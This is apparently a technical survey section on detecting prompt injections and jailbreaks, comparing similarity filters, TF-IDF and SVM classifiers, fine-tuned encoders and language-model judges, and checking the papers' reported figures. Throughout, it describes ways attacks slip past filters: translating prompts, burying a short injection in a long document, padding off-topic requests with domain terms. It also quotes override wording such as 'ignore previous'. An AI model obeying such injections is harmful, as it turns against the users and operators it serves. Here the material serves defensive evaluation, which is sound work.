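Alanova and colleagues studied whether a store of English attack prompts could protect a model in other languages. Translating an attack can weaken a model's own defences. Without any filter, 14 of 500 English attacks from the prompt-injection-safety dataset succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 214 succeeded after M2M100 translated the same 500 into Russian.

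They tested English prompts and translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using both Google Translate and M2M100. They also compared BGE-M3 with two other multilingual embedding models, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3. The four test sets were:

- prompt-injection-safety, the collection that also supplied the store;
- safe-guard-prompt-injection ("Safe-Guard" below), another collection made up largely of standard injections and jailbreaks;
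- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests;
- Aegis 2.0, Nvidia's collection of varied unsafe and safe content.

They sampled 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts from each of the larger collections. This table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, as a range across the six combinations of language and translator.

| Test set | BGE-M3, English | BGE-M3, translated | E5-large, English | E5-large, translated | Jina v3, English | Jina v3, translated |
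|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% | 24.4% | 4.8–17.0% | 12.4% | 7.0–10.1% |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% | 95.2% | 74.8–82.8% | 93.8% | 79.3–91.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% | 15.0% | 5.0–10.0% | 19.0% | 6.0–16.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% | 3.9% | 1.7–6.4% | 3.8% | 3.9–7.3% |

Translating the prompts reduces recall less than changing the test set does. On Safe-Guard, BGE-M3's recall falls by 4 to 13 points when the prompts are translated, which is a good result for a store with no entries in those languages. On Aegis, every model detects fewer than 10% of attacks in every language. The choice of embedding model can still matter. On Chinese prompts translated by M2M100 from prompt-injection-safety, BGE-M3 detects 21.6% of attacks and E5-large only 4.8%, although their recall is almost equal in English.

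All the foreign-language prompts were translated from English, so the study doesn't show how well the store would catch attacks first written in Arabic or Chinese, which might use local references and phrasing. The JailbreakBench figures are also rough, because with 100 harmless prompts, a 1% limit on false alarms allows only one.

The paper reports two sets of AUCs that disagree. For M2M100's Russian translations of Safe-Guard, one table gives 0.854 and another 0.985. The lower value can't be right. At one reported threshold, the filter catches 93.1% of attacks and passes 95.4% of harmless prompts. A random attack therefore scores above the threshold and a random harmless prompt below it 0.931 × 0.954 = 88.8% of the time, and the AUC must be at least that high. So cross-language detection on Safe-Guard works better than the paper's main text suggests.

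### One threshold, four results

Alanova and colleagues report good results on the two collections of standard attacks and poor results on the two more varied ones. The AUCs partly support this division, but at a 1% false positive rate, the result on prompt-injection-safety is much closer to the one on JailbreakBench than to the one on Safe-Guard. This is odd, because the stored prompts came from prompt-injection-safety.

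The harmless prompts explain this. The paper proposes a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, and the rates in its store-size tests are consistent with that threshold for English prompts.

| Test set, English prompts | Attacks flagged near 0.66 | Harmless prompts flagged near 0.66 | Threshold for 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 98.1% | 80.1% | about 0.79 |
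| Safe-Guard | 94.0% | 1.8% | 0.68 |
| JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 55.0% | 0.81 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28.8% | 11.8% | 0.81 |

Nearly all the attacks in prompt-injection-safety are similar to stored attack prompts, but so are most of the harmless prompts. To avoid flagging the harmless ones, the similarity threshold has to rise to about 0.79, and only a quarter of the attacks score above that. Most attacks in Aegis are very different from the stored prompts. Storing more attack prompts might help with Aegis, but it could hardly help with prompt-injection-safety.

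According to the paper, a value of 0.66 gives a false positive rate of about 1% on English validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the store. The 80.1% in the table is hard to reconcile with that rate. The 0.66 value suits Safe-Guard, but an operator who used it for other traffic could block most users.

A single threshold also treats languages unequally. On prompt-injection-safety, a filter with a threshold of about 0.66 flagged 80.1% of harmless English prompts and 29.0% of harmless Arabic prompts translated by M2M100. Recall was also lower in Arabic. English prompts are apparently more similar to stored English attacks regardless of content, so a shared threshold is stricter for English speakers and lets through more attacks in Arabic. Separate thresholds would correct this if the operator can identify the language of a prompt and has enough harmless prompts in each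 language to set them.

Thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. On Aegis, 96% of harmless English prompts scored above 0.47 with BGE-M3, and 98% scored above 0.79 with E5-large. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little unless you know which model produced it. Developers still hard-code thresholds. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audited nine checks that compare cosine similarity with a constant and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The checks decide different things, such as whether an answer is correct or a document is redundant, so the right threshold would differ for each decision even with the same model.

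### The 96.2% fall in successful jailbreaks

Alanova and colleagues also tested the filter with three language models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted successful jailbreaks with and without it. On prompt-injection-safety, they report that successful jailbreaks fell by an average of 96.2%. In the abstract, they report large reductions of this kind under strict limits on false positives. Yet at a 1% false-positive rate, the filter catches only 20% to 26% of attacks in that collection, which would ordinarily reduce successful jailbreaks by a similar percentage.

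The appendices don't give the similarity threshold, but the number of attacks that passed the filter can be calculated from their figures. The success rate with the filter in place is the share of those attacks that succeeded. For Russian prompts translated by M2M100, the paper reports five successful attacks against Qwen3-4B, a rate of 62.5%. That means eight of the 500 attacks passed, so the filter blocked 98.4%. The same calculation for the other translated prompts gives between 4 and 14 passes, or a recall of 97% to 99%.

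A threshold set for 1% false positives would have let through nearly 400 of the 500 attacks. The most likely explanation for the 96.2% is that the threshold was far lower. Even near 0.66, where the filter flagged 55% of harmless Russian prompts from Google Translate, it caught only 91% of the attacks, and in the jailbreak test it caught 99%. Alternatively, the 500 attacks may have been unusually similar to the stored prompts, perhaps because some of them had been stored. Either way, the 96.2% doesn't show how well the filter works at an acceptable false positive rate.

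The table below shows the same calculation for translated prompts in the other test sets. The harmless prompts come from the paper's threshold and store-size tests, where the filter had about the same recall. The last column is the paper's average, which includes English.

| Test set | Recall at 1% false positives | Attacks blocked in the jailbreak test | Harmless prompts flagged at that recall | Reported fall in successful jailbreaks |
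|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 20–23% | 97–99% | not reported | 96.2% |
| Safe-Guard | 79–88% | 69–77% | 0.1–0.3% | 50.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 14–21% | 48–70% | 32–46% | 43.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 4.5–6.4% | 20–27% | 7–10% | 18.6% |

The four falls come from very different settings, so they can't show how well the method works on harder material. The Safe-Guard figure is lower than 96.2% but much more impressive, because the filter flagged almost no harmless prompts. It is also probably too low, since the counts the paper gives for each model and language average 63%, or 59% for the translated prompts alone.

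On Safe-Guard, the filter blocked about 72% of translated attacks but only 59% of those that worked on the models, so the successful attacks were harder to catch than the rest. Perhaps the best-known templates are both the easiest to match and the ones models have learned to refuse. If so, a filter's recall overstates the protection it adds.

### Same subject, different intent

An embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its writer's intent. A customer who asks how criminals empty bank accounts so that she can protect her own uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to empty one. If the stored attack prompts include the criminal's version, her question may be closer to it than many real attacks are. JailbreakBench is a hard test because its harmless requests match the harmful ones by theme.

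In the extreme case, a rewrite reverses an instruction's meaning. One of the checks in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* decides whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original, and as the title indicates, such checks accept reversals. Adding "never" to a long instruction changes only one word and leaves most of what the embedding records unchanged.

A filter can also keep a second store, of harmless prompts. It then finds the nearest attack and the nearest harmless example, and blocks the prompt only if the attack is closer by some margin. In the earlier example, the nearest attack had a similarity of 0.96. If the second store contains (5/13, 12/13, 0), which has a similarity of 0.97 to the prompt, a filter that goes by the nearest example alone lets the prompt pass. Adding harmless examples can only reduce the number of flags, the reverse of adding attacks. This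 may stop the filter from blocking some harmless prompts, but it may also let through an attack that resembles a harmless example.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a compact version of this method. They first fine-tuned the embedding model to place prompts with the same label close together and prompts with different labels far apart. They then grouped the harmful and the harmless examples separately into 4 to 12 clusters each and stored only the cluster centres. On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the detector classified 94.1% of prompts correctly. It missed 6.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones.

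Most of that depends on the fine-tuning, which removes the advantage of needing no training. With the original embedding model, accuracy was 14.8 points lower, at about 79%. The fine-tuned detector also did much worse on datasets other than its own. Qiu and Li tested twelve pairings, building it on one dataset and testing it on another, and on average it missed 26.1% of harmful items and flagged 32.6% of harmless ones. The second store is therefore useful mainly when its examples come from the application's own traffic.

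Even then, subject matter causes false alarms. Another of Qiu and Li's datasets contains multi-turn conversations, including some that are harmless in purpose but full of harmful or toxic vocabulary. They re-scored each conversation after every user turn and counted it as blocked if any score reached the threshold. The detector blocked none of the 168 completely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 with harmful vocabulary.

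*SemGuard* (Abughallous and Abufakher, 2026) describes an open-source filter for Arabic and English that also compares prompts with safe examples, including questions from students and security researchers. A small classifier trained on the similarities makes the decision, and a further check lets educational questions through. The paper reports an F1 of 0.992 on Arabic attacks, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark has only 807 examples and nobody else seems to have tested the filter.

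*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) instead tries to remove the prompts' subject matter before comparing them. Its system reduces each known attack and each incoming prompt to an abstract "essence". If any stored essence is similar enough to the new one, the system retrieves the five nearest along with their original prompts. If none is, it classifies the prompt directly rather than assuming it is safe. The extra steps make the check slower than a plain lookup.

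### Short attacks in long texts

BGE-M3 produces 1,024 numbers for a ten-word question and for a ten-page contract. In the contract, a one-sentence injection contributes only a little to the result. A simplified model shows how quickly the similarity can fall. Suppose an embedding is the average of its sentences' vectors, one sentence exactly matches a stored attack, and the other *n* − 1 sentences all point in a single direction at right angles to it. The cosine with the stored attack is then

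1 ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)²)

If the attack is one sentence in ten, the similarity is 0.11, even though the attack is an exact copy of a stored one. Real similarities also fall, but less steeply, because even unrelated texts usually have cosines well above zero.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed a mildly worded injection inside a harmless document, and three trained detectors gave it attack probabilities of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The highest score came from ProtectAI's detector. The harmless document lowered that detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it, so the meaning of the surrounding text mattered and not just its length. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 gave the mild injection almost no weight even when it stood alone. These detectors classify prompts instead of comparing them with stored attacks, so the result may not carry over exactly to similarity filters.

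The usual remedy is to split a long text into overlapping passages, embed each one and act on the highest score. The injection then makes up a larger part of at least one passage. But each added passage is another chance for a false alarm. If each passage has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless document of twenty passages has an 18% chance of being blocked. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together because the passages of one document share a subject. An operator should still set the threshold using whole documents. Alanova and colleagues leave the effect of prompt length to future work and do not measure the gain from splitting.

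### New kinds of attack

A new kind of attack has no close neighbour in the store until somebody adds one, and even known types can be poorly covered. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) uses stored examples to decide which injection detectors to run on a prompt, and reports how often the ten nearest examples include one of the same type as the prompt. They did for 99% of harmless prompts but only 67% of attacks. Among attacks, the rate was 93% for instruction overrides, about 70% for tool misuse and credential theft, and lower for the three rarest types, which each had 30 or fewer stored examples.

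Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a similarity filter on 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts, many of which combined role-play, overrides and several steps of reasoning. With the filter, roughly 25% to 30% of the prompts still succeeded against the larger of the small open models they tested. A keyword filter did worse, with about 42% succeeding against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These rates reflect the models' own refusals as well as the filtering, and the tests without defences used different prompts, so the results don't show how much the similarity filter contributed.

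Updating the store is quick. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) added examples of three new attacks to a database of known ones. Its system uses the retrieved examples to show the model how to respond safely. For two of the three attacks, 8 to 16 examples were enough for the search to retrieve the right type almost every time. This measure covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts would also match the new entries.

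Alanova and colleagues kept their store fixed but suggest a way to update it. The operator collects attacks that the filter missed in use, groups them by embedding to find emerging types, and has several language models check each candidate before adding it. That check matters more in working tools that add entries automatically, because one bad entry can block prompts on a whole subject.

At a fixed threshold, adding entries to the store can only increase false positives, so an operator should rerun a set of recent harmless prompts after every update. If the false positive rate has gone up, the operator can find the responsible entries in the record of matches. Deleting one of these entries affects only prompts that no other entry would have flagged, whereas raising the threshold makes matching stricter for every entry, so the filter misses more attacks.

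## Simple classifiers trained on word counts or embeddings

A trained classifier learns from harmless prompts as well as attacks, unlike a filter that only compares prompts with stored attacks. Training therefore gives little weight to features that attacks share with harmless prompts on the same subject, because those features don't help to tell the two apart.

### A learned line

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first measuring how much a text concerns bank fraud and the second how much it asks for help with a crime. (The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.) The training set contains one attack, (0.9, 0.5), and one harmless question on the same subject, (0.9, 0.1). Two new prompts then arrive.

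| New prompt | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the known attack | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks how fraudsters empty accounts | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.96 | −0.5 |
| An attack on another subject | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.76 | 2.5 |

A filter that compares prompts only with the known attack can't get both right, because any threshold low enough to catch the new attack also blocks the customer. The classifier uses the score

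0 × x₁ + 5 × x₂ − 1.5

and blocks a prompt if the result is above zero. It ignores the first number because both training examples have the same value there. On a graph, the boundary is a horizontal line at x₂ = 0.3, and the customer's question falls just below it.

A second store of harmless prompts would also have handled these two cases. But a store has to keep and search every example, while a linear classifier condenses the examples into one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant. A BGE-M3 embedding has 1,024 numbers, so scoring a prompt takes about a thousand multiplications, compared with 14 million to search the store that Alanova and colleagues built. With either method, most of the computation goes into producing the embedding.

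### Choosing the weights

A linear support vector machine (SVM) picks the line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In the example, the line at 0.3 is 0.2 away from each training prompt, and no other line leaves as much room on both sides. With 1,024 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in 1,024 dimensions. To make a prediction, the filter still multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds the constant, which gives w·x + b.

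Real attacks and harmless prompts overlap, so training has to allow some examples on the wrong side. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is 1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt. The first term favours a wide gap, since the gap's width is 2 ÷ ‖w‖. The second adds a penalty for every example that is inside the gap or on the wrong side of the line, and C sets the size of the penalty. If C is large enough, training on the two examples above gives exactly the weights 0 and 5 and the constant −1.5.

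Logistic regression calculates the same kind of score, z, and turns it into a probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

With the weights above, the customer's question would have a 38% probability of being an attack and the new attack 92%. Logistic regression would learn somewhat different weights, because it fits probabilities instead of maximising a gap.

Training a classifier on "frozen" embeddings means setting only the classifier's weights and leaving the embedding model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the embedding model, which takes more computation and usually more care.

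### Counting words instead

A classifier can also work without an embedding model. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives a prompt one number for each word in the training vocabulary:

TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N ÷ df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word *t* occurs in prompt *d*, N is the number of training prompts, and df(t) is the number of them that contain *t*. Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts, of which all contain "the", 100 contain "instructions" and 10 contain "ignore". In a new prompt that uses each word once, "the" gets ln(1) = 0, "instructions" gets ln(10) ≈ 2.3 and "ignore" gets ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Software packages vary the formula slightly, often by rescaling each prompt's values so that long prompts don't get larger ones.

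If an SVM has learned a weight of 0.6 for "ignore", 0.3 for "instructions" and a constant of −2, the prompt scores

0.6 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 2.3 − 2 = 1.45

and the filter blocks it. A word that never occurred in training has no weight at all. An attack written entirely in unfamiliar words would score −2, the same as an empty prompt, and the filter would pass it with some confidence.

Counting single words also discards their order, so developers often count n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring words or characters. A phrase such as "ignore previous" then gets its own weight, and character n-grams can still match when a word is misspelled.

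In *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, the security company Trend Micro chose TF-IDF over embeddings because its researchers suspected that an embedding model trained on general web text would miss phrases and suffixes peculiar to attacks. This is plausible for machine-generated suffixes, which look unlike text on the web, but less so for attacks written in ordinary sentences.

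### PromptScreen

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptScreen, the best-documented filter of this kind, which is built around TF-IDF and a linear SVM. PromptScreen first converts the prompt to lower case, turns emoji into words and removes punctuation. It then keeps only alphabetic tokens, drops common English words and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "instructions" becomes "instruction".

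Removing common words and reducing the rest to their base forms makes the vocabulary smaller, but it can erase a difference in meaning. Standard lists of common words include "do", "not" and "the", so "ignore the instructions" and "do not ignore the instructions" both become "ignore instruction".

The data consist of 30,937 prompts: 18,701 jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections and 10,136 harmless prompts. Rao and colleagues used over 28,000 for training and kept more than 2,000 for testing, with no prompt in both sets. They compared the SVM with two of the system's other parts, a pair of ready-made classifiers for toxicity and jailbreaks, and ShieldGemma-2B, a Google model that judges text against safety guidelines.

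| Filter | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF and linear SVM | 96.5% | 13.0% | 93.4% |
| Toxicity and jailbreak classifiers | 50.6% | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 35.1% |

The SVM flagged 13% of harmless prompts. This is easy to overlook because the paper treats "harmless" as the positive class, so it reports the result as a "sensitivity" of 87.0%. Its "specificity" of 96.5% is the share of attacks that the SVM caught. About two thirds of the test prompts were attacks, which keeps the accuracy high. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the SVM's flags would be correct.

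The rate could be even higher in real use. Rao and colleagues removed by hand any harmless prompts that might resemble an attack, so the test contains few of the hard cases a deployed filter would receive.

The paper cites ShieldGemma's poor result as evidence that the attacks are difficult even for strong defences. A simpler explanation is that the SVM had trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts and ShieldGemma hadn't. ShieldGemma also looks for harmful content, which an injection may not contain. The three filters had very different false positive rates, so their accuracies don't show which would catch more attacks if those rates were equal.

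The paper reports that average completion time fell from about 450 seconds with ShieldGemma to 47 seconds with the SVM. These times cover the whole pipeline, since multiplying a few thousand word counts by their weights takes almost no time. The GuardChain paper, which describes a three-stage jailbreak filter, gives a more useful figure. A TF-IDF and SVM classifier took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a server without a graphics processor and cost under 20 cents per million prompts.

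The same paper shows that such a classifier catches far fewer jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources. When the training and test prompts came from a random split of the same collections, the SVM on word n-grams caught 95.5% of jailbreaks and flagged about 3% of harmless prompts. On test prompts from collections absent from training, it caught only 27.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 7 of the 100 harmless prompts. PromptScreen's 96.5% also comes from a random split.

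A tree-based classifier that also used TF-IDF gave 72.2% of the unfamiliar attacks a confidently harmless score, so escalating uncertain cases would not have caught them. This is to be expected when the words that signal an attack have no weight. Obfuscated prompts caused much less trouble. The SVM caught 91.2% of these attacks when it used word n-grams and 93.0% when it used character n-grams.

### Training compared with lookup

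In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) compare a trained classifier with a similarity filter. They collected 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and used 80% for training. The similarity filter stored both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and gave each new prompt the label of the nearest stored one. With Nvidia's NV-Embed embeddings, it caught 88.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts. A small neural network trained on the same embeddings caught 86.9% and flagged 2.4%.

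The two methods performed almost equally well. Both had harmless examples to work with, which may matter more than whether a method stores the examples or trains on them. However, the best detector in the study was a trained one. It was a random forest, which averages the decisions of many small decision trees, and it used embeddings from a different model called Snowflake. It flagged only 0.9% of harmless prompts but caught fewer jailbreaks, 78.1%.

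The other study, *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026), looks at how to stop people from using an assistant for Japanese export-control questions to handle unrelated requests at the operator's expense. Its filter averages the embeddings of 86 genuine export-control questions and refuses any prompt too far from that average, called the centroid. An attack store does the opposite and refuses prompts that are close to known attacks. The study compares the centroid filter with a linear SVM trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

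Adding export-control terms to unrelated questions might get them past a filter. The table gives the share of 336 such questions that each filter refused in a test.

| Embedding model | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE with Gemma 2 | 98.2% | 51.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| BGE-M3 | 97.0% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| E5-large | 98.2% | 68.5% | 55.1% | 8.9% |
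| Japanese BERT | 96.4% | 64.3% | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89.3% | 56.5% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust, but this is clearly true only with the Gemma 2 embeddings. With the other four models, the SVM refused more of these questions at both settings. On a smaller set of 34, the centroid also refused more with Japanese BERT when four or five terms were added. The researchers suggest that the centroid works as a "purity filter", so that even relevant terms push a question away from the centre if they dilute its meaning. If that were a general property of centroids, it should appear with the other models too.

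The 100% figure is also hard to interpret, because Rzepka and colleagues report no refusal rate for new, genuine questions about export controls. They set the threshold using the same 172 questions they used for training. A real exporter might well use five technical terms in one sentence.

The switch to English has the same problem. The researchers translated the 34 unrelated questions into English, without added terms, and gave them to the filters trained on Japanese. The SVM refused at least 33 of the 34 with every embedding model, and the centroid refused between 27 and 34. With Japanese BERT, both methods refused all 34, perhaps because the model was trained only on Japanese and any English text is unlike its training data. Filters that use it might refuse a genuine English question just as readily. None of these results directly measure jailbreak detection, since many of the unrelated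 questions were innocent, such as what kind of disorder ADHD is.

### The claim about false positives below 1%

Alanova and colleagues write that simple classifiers on frozen embeddings outperform fine-tuned models at false positive rates below 1%, which would give operators better results for less work. They cite two papers, one by Galinkin and Sablotny and the other Ayub and Majumdar's *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024), but neither tests the claim.

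Galinkin and Sablotny come closer. They compared their random forest with several public detectors, of which an early version of Prompt Guard did best.

| Test set | Random forest: recall | Random forest: false positives | Prompt Guard: recall | Prompt Guard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own held-out prompts | 78.1% | 0.9% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% | 81.3% | 2.0% |
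| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 50.7% |

The random forest stays below 1% on all three sets, and Prompt Guard on none. Comparing the two below 1% would require raising Prompt Guard's threshold and measuring its remaining recall. On ToxicChat, a collection of chat prompts with relatively few jailbreaks, the random forest missed four in five jailbreaks.

Training data explains part of the difference. Galinkin and Sablotny trained the random forest themselves but used the public detectors as they were. Most of their training prompts came from a collection by Shen and colleagues, which is also the source of JailbreakHub. The JailbreakHub test may therefore include prompts from the random forest's training data, or close variants of them. *GuardNet* (2026), a later paper on small neural detectors, nevertheless cites this result as evidence that simple classifiers can beat larger ones.

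Ayub and Majumdar had far more data, with 467,057 distinct prompts, of which 23.5% were attacks. They again compared their own classifiers with unmodified public detectors. Their best classifier was a random forest on OpenAI embeddings, with an AUC of 0.764. Logistic regression reached only 0.61 to 0.64, depending on the embedding model. They do not report recall at a 1% false positive rate.

The comparison also has a problem with how it labels its metrics. One public detector has an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level, but a precision of 0.762. At chance, precision should be close to the share of attacks, 0.235. The published figure is instead close to the share of harmless prompts, 0.765, so it is probably the precision for harmless prompts. The random forest's precision of 0.867 and recall of 0.870 look like averages over both classes. If so, and if its AUC was calculated from yes-or-no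 decisions, the forest caught about 56% of attacks and flagged about 3.6% of harmless prompts.

Later evidence for the claim is mixed. According to *GuardNet*, Corll's linear SVM on character n-grams had an F1 of 0.921, against 0.591 for Prompt Guard 2 on the same test set. Corll credits a carefully designed training set, which he argues lets a linear classifier work with far less data. He may be right, but this is another comparison with a detector that its developers had trained on different data. His classifier also uses character counts, so the result is weak evidence about frozen embeddings. Qiu and Li's detector depended heavily on fine-tuning the embedding model, which is evidence against freezing it.

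In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers conjecture that training a model specifically to spot injections is important for low false positive rates. They had tested only general models prompted with examples. They planned to fine-tune simple classification heads on top of pre-trained models, which would resemble the classifiers in this section if those models stayed frozen.

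The GuardChain tests used the same jailbreak data to train both kinds of detector, although the simple ones used TF-IDF rather than embeddings. On familiar sources, the F1 scores of the SVM and two fine-tuned transformer models were within about 1.5 points of one another. On unfamiliar sources, the fine-tuned models caught 48% and 67% of attacks, compared with 27% for the SVM, but they also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts.

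## Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers and language-model judges

A classifier that counts single words gives these two sentences the same score:

- Ignore the warning and do not follow the instructions.
- Follow the instructions and do not ignore the warning.

They contain the same nine words. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would separate them only if those pairs had occurred in training. A fine-tuned classifier and a language-model judge both take account of word order and represent each word according to the words around it. Frozen embeddings also reflect word order, but their developers trained them for general similarity, so they may capture the differences that matter for spotting attacks less clearly.

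### How a fine-tuned encoder decides

Developers usually build a fine-tuned filter on an encoder, a language model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are two widely used encoders. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens and starts with one vector for each. Every layer then updates each vector using the others, through a calculation called attention. For token *i*, the core of the update is

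hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ ÷ √d)

Here vⱼ is the information that token *j* can pass on, and aᵢⱼ is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. The shares add up to 1. Each share depends on how well a vector q, computed from token *i*, matches a vector k, computed from token *j*. The length of those vectors is *d*.

Suppose for simplicity that v is a single number, 3 for "ignore" and −3 for "not". In the second sentence above, "not" applies to "ignore". If the attention weights for "ignore" are 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on "not", the result is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, which makes "ignore" neutral. In the first sentence, "not" applies to "follow". If the weights for "ignore" are 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on "not", the result is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, which makes "ignore" suspicious.

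After the last layer, the filter takes one vector for the whole prompt and applies the logistic formula from the previous section. An encoder often has more than a hundred million adjustable weights, so it can learn finer distinctions than a linear classifier, but it can also learn chance patterns in a small training set.

### How a judge decides

A language-model judge is a general model that receives written instructions, such as "decide whether the following text is a prompt injection", followed by the text, and writes a verdict. If the operator needs a score, they can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". The operator doesn't have to train a model and can describe the application in the instructions. This is useful because "reply only in French" is a normal request to a translation tool but suspicious in a CV.

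A judge can use this context only if the operator supplies it. In *JavelinGuard*, a security vendor's paper, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) asked GPT-4o to classify 125 texts from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections. GPT-4o caught 7 of the 67 attacks and flagged 13 of the 58 harmless texts. The researchers kept the instructions short for speed and didn't tune them, so a judge with better instructions might do much better.

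A fine-tuned classifier can also consider an application's purpose if the input includes it. The detector that Jacob and colleagues trained takes the application's prompt and the inserted data as a single input. Some attacks in their benchmark add an unrelated instruction to the data, with no override wording that a rule could match. To catch these, the detector has to detect, for example, that a passage submitted for summary ends with an instruction. Their best version is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so fine-tuned classifiers and language-model judges overlap.

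### Four detectors on three unfamiliar test sets

Akinrele and Gowda compared simple and fine-tuned detectors trained on the same data, which few studies do. The training set had 694 prompts, 504 of them attacks. It combined two collections made up mostly of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with a collection of prompt injections from the company Deepset. They repeated the training on three random splits of the same pool and then tested each detector on three sets from other sources:

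- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca;
- 339 injections and 339 hard negatives from NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing typical attack words;
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a benchmark by the company Qualifire ("standard injections" below).

The table gives the average and standard deviation of recall over the three splits, at a 1% false positive rate. The second column is for test prompts from the training sources.

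| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench with Alpaca | Hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 27.6% ± 23.0 | 11.1% ± 4.4 | 23.2% ± 9.1 | 3.8% ± 1.2 |
| Frozen embeddings with logistic regression | 50.8% ± 13.2 | 18.7% ± 1.5 | 1.4% ± 0.2 | 6.3% ± 0.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 55.1% ± 9.9 | 43.6% ± 4.4 | 11.1% ± 10.9 | 10.0% ± 2.1 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 74.4% ± 11.9 | 33.7% ± 0.4 | 35.2% ± 19.2 | 9.8% ± 5.3 |

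Fine-tuning helps most on HarmBench, where RoBERTa catches about four times as many attacks as TF-IDF. HarmBench is also the test source most similar to the training set, which consisted largely of similar harmful requests. On standard injections, every detector misses at least nine in ten attacks.

On the hard negatives, TF-IDF word counts beat both RoBERTa and the frozen embeddings. They also have the highest AUC there, 0.92 compared with 0.88 for DeBERTa, and at a 10% false-positive rate they catch 75% of attacks compared with DeBERTa's 64%. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to explicit wording that the injections in this set share and that word counts can detect. If so, the result reflects the test set more than a general strength of TF-IDF.

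In Akinrele and Gowda's tests, adding keyword flags (yes-or-no features for override phrases, mentions of system prompts and similar cues) cut TF-IDF's recall on the hard negatives from 23.2% to 1.1%. The harmless sentences contain the same cues, so the flags raise their scores along with those of the attacks. On standard injections, recall fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. The more detailed rule score worked better when its separate components were added to RoBERTa. Recall on the hard negatives rose from 11.1% to 27.9%, though AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

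They also tested LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that uses a DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI, without retraining it. On the hard negatives, it caught none of the 339 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and only one at 5%. On standard injections, it had higher recall at both rates than any detector they had trained, reaching 33.3% at 5%. Testing it on only one of these sets would therefore have been misleading about its performance on the other.

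### How much the small training set matters

The standard deviations are too large to support a ranking on the hard negatives. With three runs and a standard deviation of 19.2 points, DeBERTa's best and worst runs must be 33 to 38 points apart. At 5% false positives, the gap is 64 to 74 points. The runs used the same encoder, settings and pool of prompts, and differed only in the random split. A company that trains one model and tests it once could therefore get an unusually good or bad result without knowing it.

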